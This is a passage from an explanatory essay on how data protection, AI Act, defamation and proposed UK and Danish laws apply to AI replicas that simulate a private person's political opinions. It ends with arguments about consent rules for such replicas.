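The Danish rules are also not yet in force. The government announced them in summer 2025, and an early draft set 1 July 2026 as the starting date. They were still a proposal in June 2026, according to IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). The government introduced the bill that October (Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026)). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it would take effect at the turn of the year (B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026)).

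If the company published a recording of Marsh's replica giving the same answers in a clone of her voice, she could use the Tennessee law and, if they pass, the federal and Danish bills.

### Personal data

Data protection law comes closest to protecting opinions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information relating to an identifiable living person. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU, and a 2025 statute rewrote parts of it (Rijo, 2026, *Data (Use and Access) Act*).

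A model's inference about someone's opinion is very probably personal data. In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled on the case of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant who wanted to see his marked exam script. It held that the examiner's comments were Nowak's personal data, because personal data includes opinions and assessments about a person as well as facts. A replica's guess that Marsh supports rent controls is likewise information about her.

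Article 9 of the GDPR also gives political opinions extra protection by prohibiting the processing of data that reveal them, unless an exception applies. The same court held in 2022 that data can fall under Article 9 even when they reveal something sensitive only indirectly, and in 2023 that Article 9 applies whether or not the information is correct. Marsh could therefore object without saying whether the replica was right, which the nurse in the earlier example could not do in front of her colleagues. UK courts don't have to follow the 2022 and 2023 rulings but may take them into account.

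The exceptions to Article 9 include explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public". If Marsh posted that she votes Green, the company could probably use that post under the second exception. That exception is a much weaker defence for using an opinion about private schools that the model inferred from her complaints about her landlord, because she never published that opinion.

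The UK has a further exception for registered political parties, which may process people's political opinions for campaigning when this is necessary and unlikely to cause substantial damage or distress. So a party that bought access to Marsh's replica might be allowed to ask it questions that the company selling it could not. Marsh could stop the party by giving it written notice, but only if she knew about the replica.

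A company that gets someone's data from another source normally has to tell her within a month, unless that would take disproportionate effort. She can ask for a copy of the data and object to its use. If she objects, the company must stop using the data for direct marketing. It must also stop any use that relies on its own legitimate interests, unless it has compelling grounds to continue. She can demand erasure if her objection succeeds or if the company had no right to use the data in the first place, with exceptions for free expression and for research that erasure would seriously impair.

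These rules apply to the company even if it only uses the replica internally. The law exempts purely personal or household activities. That exemption might cover a man who makes a replica of his boss on his own laptop, but it doesn't cover a business. The company needs a separate justification to publish or sell the replica's answers, and a business that buys them also takes on duties towards Marsh.

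The law also applies to the company if it replaces Marsh's name with a number but can still work out who she is. It may not apply to a customer who learns only that Voter 4,812 supports rent controls. In 2025 the EU court held that data that is personal for someone who can identify the person may not be personal for someone who has no reasonable means of doing so. But if the replica quotes Marsh's posts, anyone could find her with a search engine.

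A fine-tuned replica of Marsh would probably still fall under EU data protection law even if it stored her posts only as weights. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national regulators, said in December 2024 that a model designed to reproduce information about the people in its training data cannot count as anonymous. Its example was a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to imitate it, which closely resembles an adapter trained to answer as Marsh.

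The United States has no general federal law of this kind. California's privacy act is unusual because its definition of personal information expressly includes inferences about people's preferences, attitudes and "psychological trends". The act's right to deletion is narrower. It covers information that a business collected from the consumer, whereas the company inferred Marsh's opinions itself.

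### Deception

The EU's AI Act mainly protects the people who read a replica's answers. Article 50, which is due to apply from 2 August 2026, requires that people who interact directly with an AI system be told that it is one, unless this is obvious. If the company let the public chat with Marsh's replica, it would have to tell them that they were talking to a machine, but the Act would not require it to ask Marsh's permission.

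Article 50 also requires a label on deepfakes, but the Act defines these as image, audio or video content, as Mondaq notes. A separate rule requires a label on AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A website could therefore publish the replica's views on immigration without this label if an editor reviewed the article and took responsibility for it. The editor might check the grammar and tone without asking Marsh whether she holds those views.

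The Act's ban on harmful manipulation, in force since February 2025, could protect Marsh if someone used the replica against her. It prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must lead her, or be likely to lead her, to a decision she would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Merely asking the replica about private schools doesn't meet this test. Even if a fraudster rehearsed on the replica, Marsh would have trouble proving that the rehearsal changed her decision, because personal data have added little to persuasion in most experiments.

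Election law is stricter about targeted advertising. Since October 2025, EU rules have allowed political advertisers to target people online using personal data only if the advertiser collected the data directly from the person and she explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. The rules also ban profiling based on political opinions for this purpose. Under these rules, a party could not lawfully run Marsh's replica on her posts and use its answers to choose which online advertisements to show her. British law makes it an offence to publish certain false statements about a candidate's character or conduct during an election, but this doesn't protect Marsh, who isn't a candidate. Many American states regulate deceptive election deepfakes, but these laws also mostly cover images, audio and video.

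### Reputation

A false report of someone's opinion can be defamatory. The claim that Marsh wants to deport her neighbours is a statement of fact about her, even though it concerns her opinion. She would have to show that the company communicated it to someone else and that it damaged her reputation. In England and Wales, the harm must be serious. In the United States, a private person generally has to prove that the publisher was at least negligent.

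Even the best Claude replicas in the Stanford study got a quarter of survey answers wrong. A company that knew its replicas were that inaccurate might find it hard to deny negligence if it presented an answer as Marsh's real view. Clearly labelling the answer as a program's guess would help the company's defence, because readers would have less reason to think worse of her and a court might treat the guess as the company's opinion about her.

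Most invented political opinions would not be defamatory. Saying wrongly that a receptionist supports rent controls may annoy her or lose her a friend, but it wouldn't make reasonable people despise her. Truth is also a defence. If the replica correctly guessed an unpopular opinion that Marsh had kept private, defamation law would not help her, although she might have a privacy claim.

A replica's answer that stays inside the company seldom causes enough harm to support a legal claim. Removing the name of the person it imitates protects the company only if readers can't recognise her from other details. "A dental receptionist" is too vague to identify anyone in a city, but it might identify someone in a village with one dentist.

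### The UK's Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill

A proposal in the British Parliament goes further than any of these rules. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, wants to ban creating digital twins of people without their explicit consent. In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, she provisionally defines a digital twin as a digital replica or electronic representation of an individual, created to simulate "human appearance and/or cognitive performance". It must also have characteristics such as speech, knowledge, "personality, values and/or preferences".

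Marsh's replica would meet this definition even without a face or a voice. Because the ban applies to creating a twin, the company would need her consent even if it never published an answer. Leaving out her name would probably not remove this requirement, since the replica would still represent her.

Onwurah's main target is the models that online platforms make of their users. She argues that companies use them to predict behaviour, target advertising and sometimes groom people towards extremes. To explain the risk to children, she asks parents to imagine someone following their child with a clipboard and noting what the child ate, watched and read. Onwurah (2026) says in her press release, *Dame Chi Onwurah MP brings to Parliament a ground-breaking bill*, that the definition will cover any algorithm or model that includes people's preferences.

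That description seems broader than the provisional definition. A streaming service's prediction that a viewer will like a detective series includes a preference, but it probably doesn't simulate her "cognitive performance". If the press release is right, the bill would regulate most personalised advertising and recommendations, and replicas that answer questions would be a small part of what it covered.

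The consent rule is based on the UK GDPR, under which consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Children under 13 could not consent, and Onwurah doesn't say whether a parent could do so for them. The rule would matter more for ordinary tastes, such as a preference for detective series, than for political opinions. UK law already restricts the processing of political opinions, but companies can often model tastes without consent on the ground of legitimate interests.

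Onwurah proposes exemptions "such as for educational research purposes or deceased individuals". The exemption for deceased individuals would leave replicas like Barbeau's replica of Jessica Pereira unprotected, even though Onwurah cites Tennessee's law, which protects people after death, as an international example. Her wording allows other exemptions, but she doesn't mention journalism or satire. She also describes Denmark's rules as if they were already law.

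Onwurah introduced the bill on 9 September 2026. Its long title, in UK Parliament's *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026), refers to regulating software that models people's "preferences or behaviours" and to individuals' rights over their data. The title doesn't mention a ban or consent, so the source for those provisions is Onwurah's account of what the bill will contain.

The next day, the UK Parliament record showed a second reading, the first full debate on a bill, planned for 13 November. The Commons sat on that date, but Onwurah's bill is not among the 22 private members' bills that UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists for second reading. The listing gives no reason.

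This often happens to such bills. The ten minute rule lets an MP make a short speech asking the Commons for permission to introduce a bill, and one opponent may reply. Permission doesn't mean that the Commons supports the bill or that there will be further debate. MPs who won a ballot get priority on the few Fridays set aside for private members' bills. According to Parallel Parliament, a bill that isn't high on the list generally needs unanimous consent to progress. In *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says*, Howse (2026) judges that this bill is unlikely to become law without government support.

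The idea could still be included in a government bill. Five days after Onwurah's speech, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which describes the existing law on AI as "patchy and confused" and calls for new legislation. The government has also been collecting evidence on data regulation and AI, and the campaign group Privacy International responded in September.

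### Arguments about protecting opinions

Laws on likeness have a gap where opinions are concerned. The gap is hard to justify on the basis of harm, since an employer who is told that Marsh wants to deport her neighbours may fire her whether the words appear in text or are spoken in a cloned voice. The history of these laws explains the gap better, because legislators were responding to fake songs, advertisements and sexual images, in which the face or voice causes most of the harm.

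In the EU and the UK, data protection law fills much of the gap in principle, and Marsh's main difficulty would be finding out that the replica existed. In most of the United States, she would have little protection against a company that used her replica in-house or sold its answers without using her name. Bukingolts (2025) warns in *Mimetic AI Systems* that the lack of a prohibition does not justify a practice. That is a fair ethical point, but legislators also have to consider which uses a prohibition would stop.

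A broad consent rule would restrict a lot of ordinary speech. Biographers and journalists often say what someone would probably have thought about an event, and satirists put words in politicians' mouths. Under such a rule, Donald Trump could have stopped DeepDrumpf, a parody of him, and a politician could block a newspaper's replica that exposed contradictions in her speeches. Exemptions for journalism and satire would help, but a publisher might not know in advance whether a court would exempt its replica.

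In the United States, such a rule might also be unconstitutional. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. The Court treated creating and sharing information as speech, so a company could argue that its prediction of Marsh's opinions deserves the same protection. But Vermont's law singled out particular speakers and purposes, and a general privacy rule might survive.

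Researchers have a different objection. They often work with old surveys or large collections of posts whose authors they can't contact, and those who do agree may be unusual. Suppose a panel is half religious and half secular, and 30% of the religious members consent to replicas compared with 60% of the secular ones. The religious share of the replicas falls to a third:

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.60) = 33%

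Researchers can give replicas of religious people more weight, but they can't easily correct for differences between religious people who agree to be replicated and those who refuse. Wary groups would also supply the least data for studies of whether replicas misrepresent them.

An exemption for research would solve this only if legislators could define research sensibly. Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, says peers debated this problem in December 2024, when the government proposed to include anything that could "reasonably be" described as scientific. The 2025 act adopted a broad definition that includes commercial research. If Onwurah's bill did the same, a company selling replicas might call its work research. But an exemption limited to "educational research" might exclude a hospital's study of patients' attitudes.

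A consent rule might also favour the large platforms that Onwurah wants to restrain. They could ask users for permission at sign-up or when the app opens, while a small research group would have to find each person. The requirement that consent be freely given limits this advantage, but only if regulators punish platforms that make refusal difficult.

A narrower law could require permission to publish or sell a replica's answers under a private person's name, with exceptions for journalism and obvious satire. It would protect Marsh from having to deny made-up opinions generated by a program, and it would barely affect research, which seldom needs to name anyone. But it would not cover the in-house models that worry Onwurah most. For those, Marsh would need a right to ask the company whether it has a replica of her and what answers the replica has given. People have that right in Britain and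 the EU, but not in most American states.
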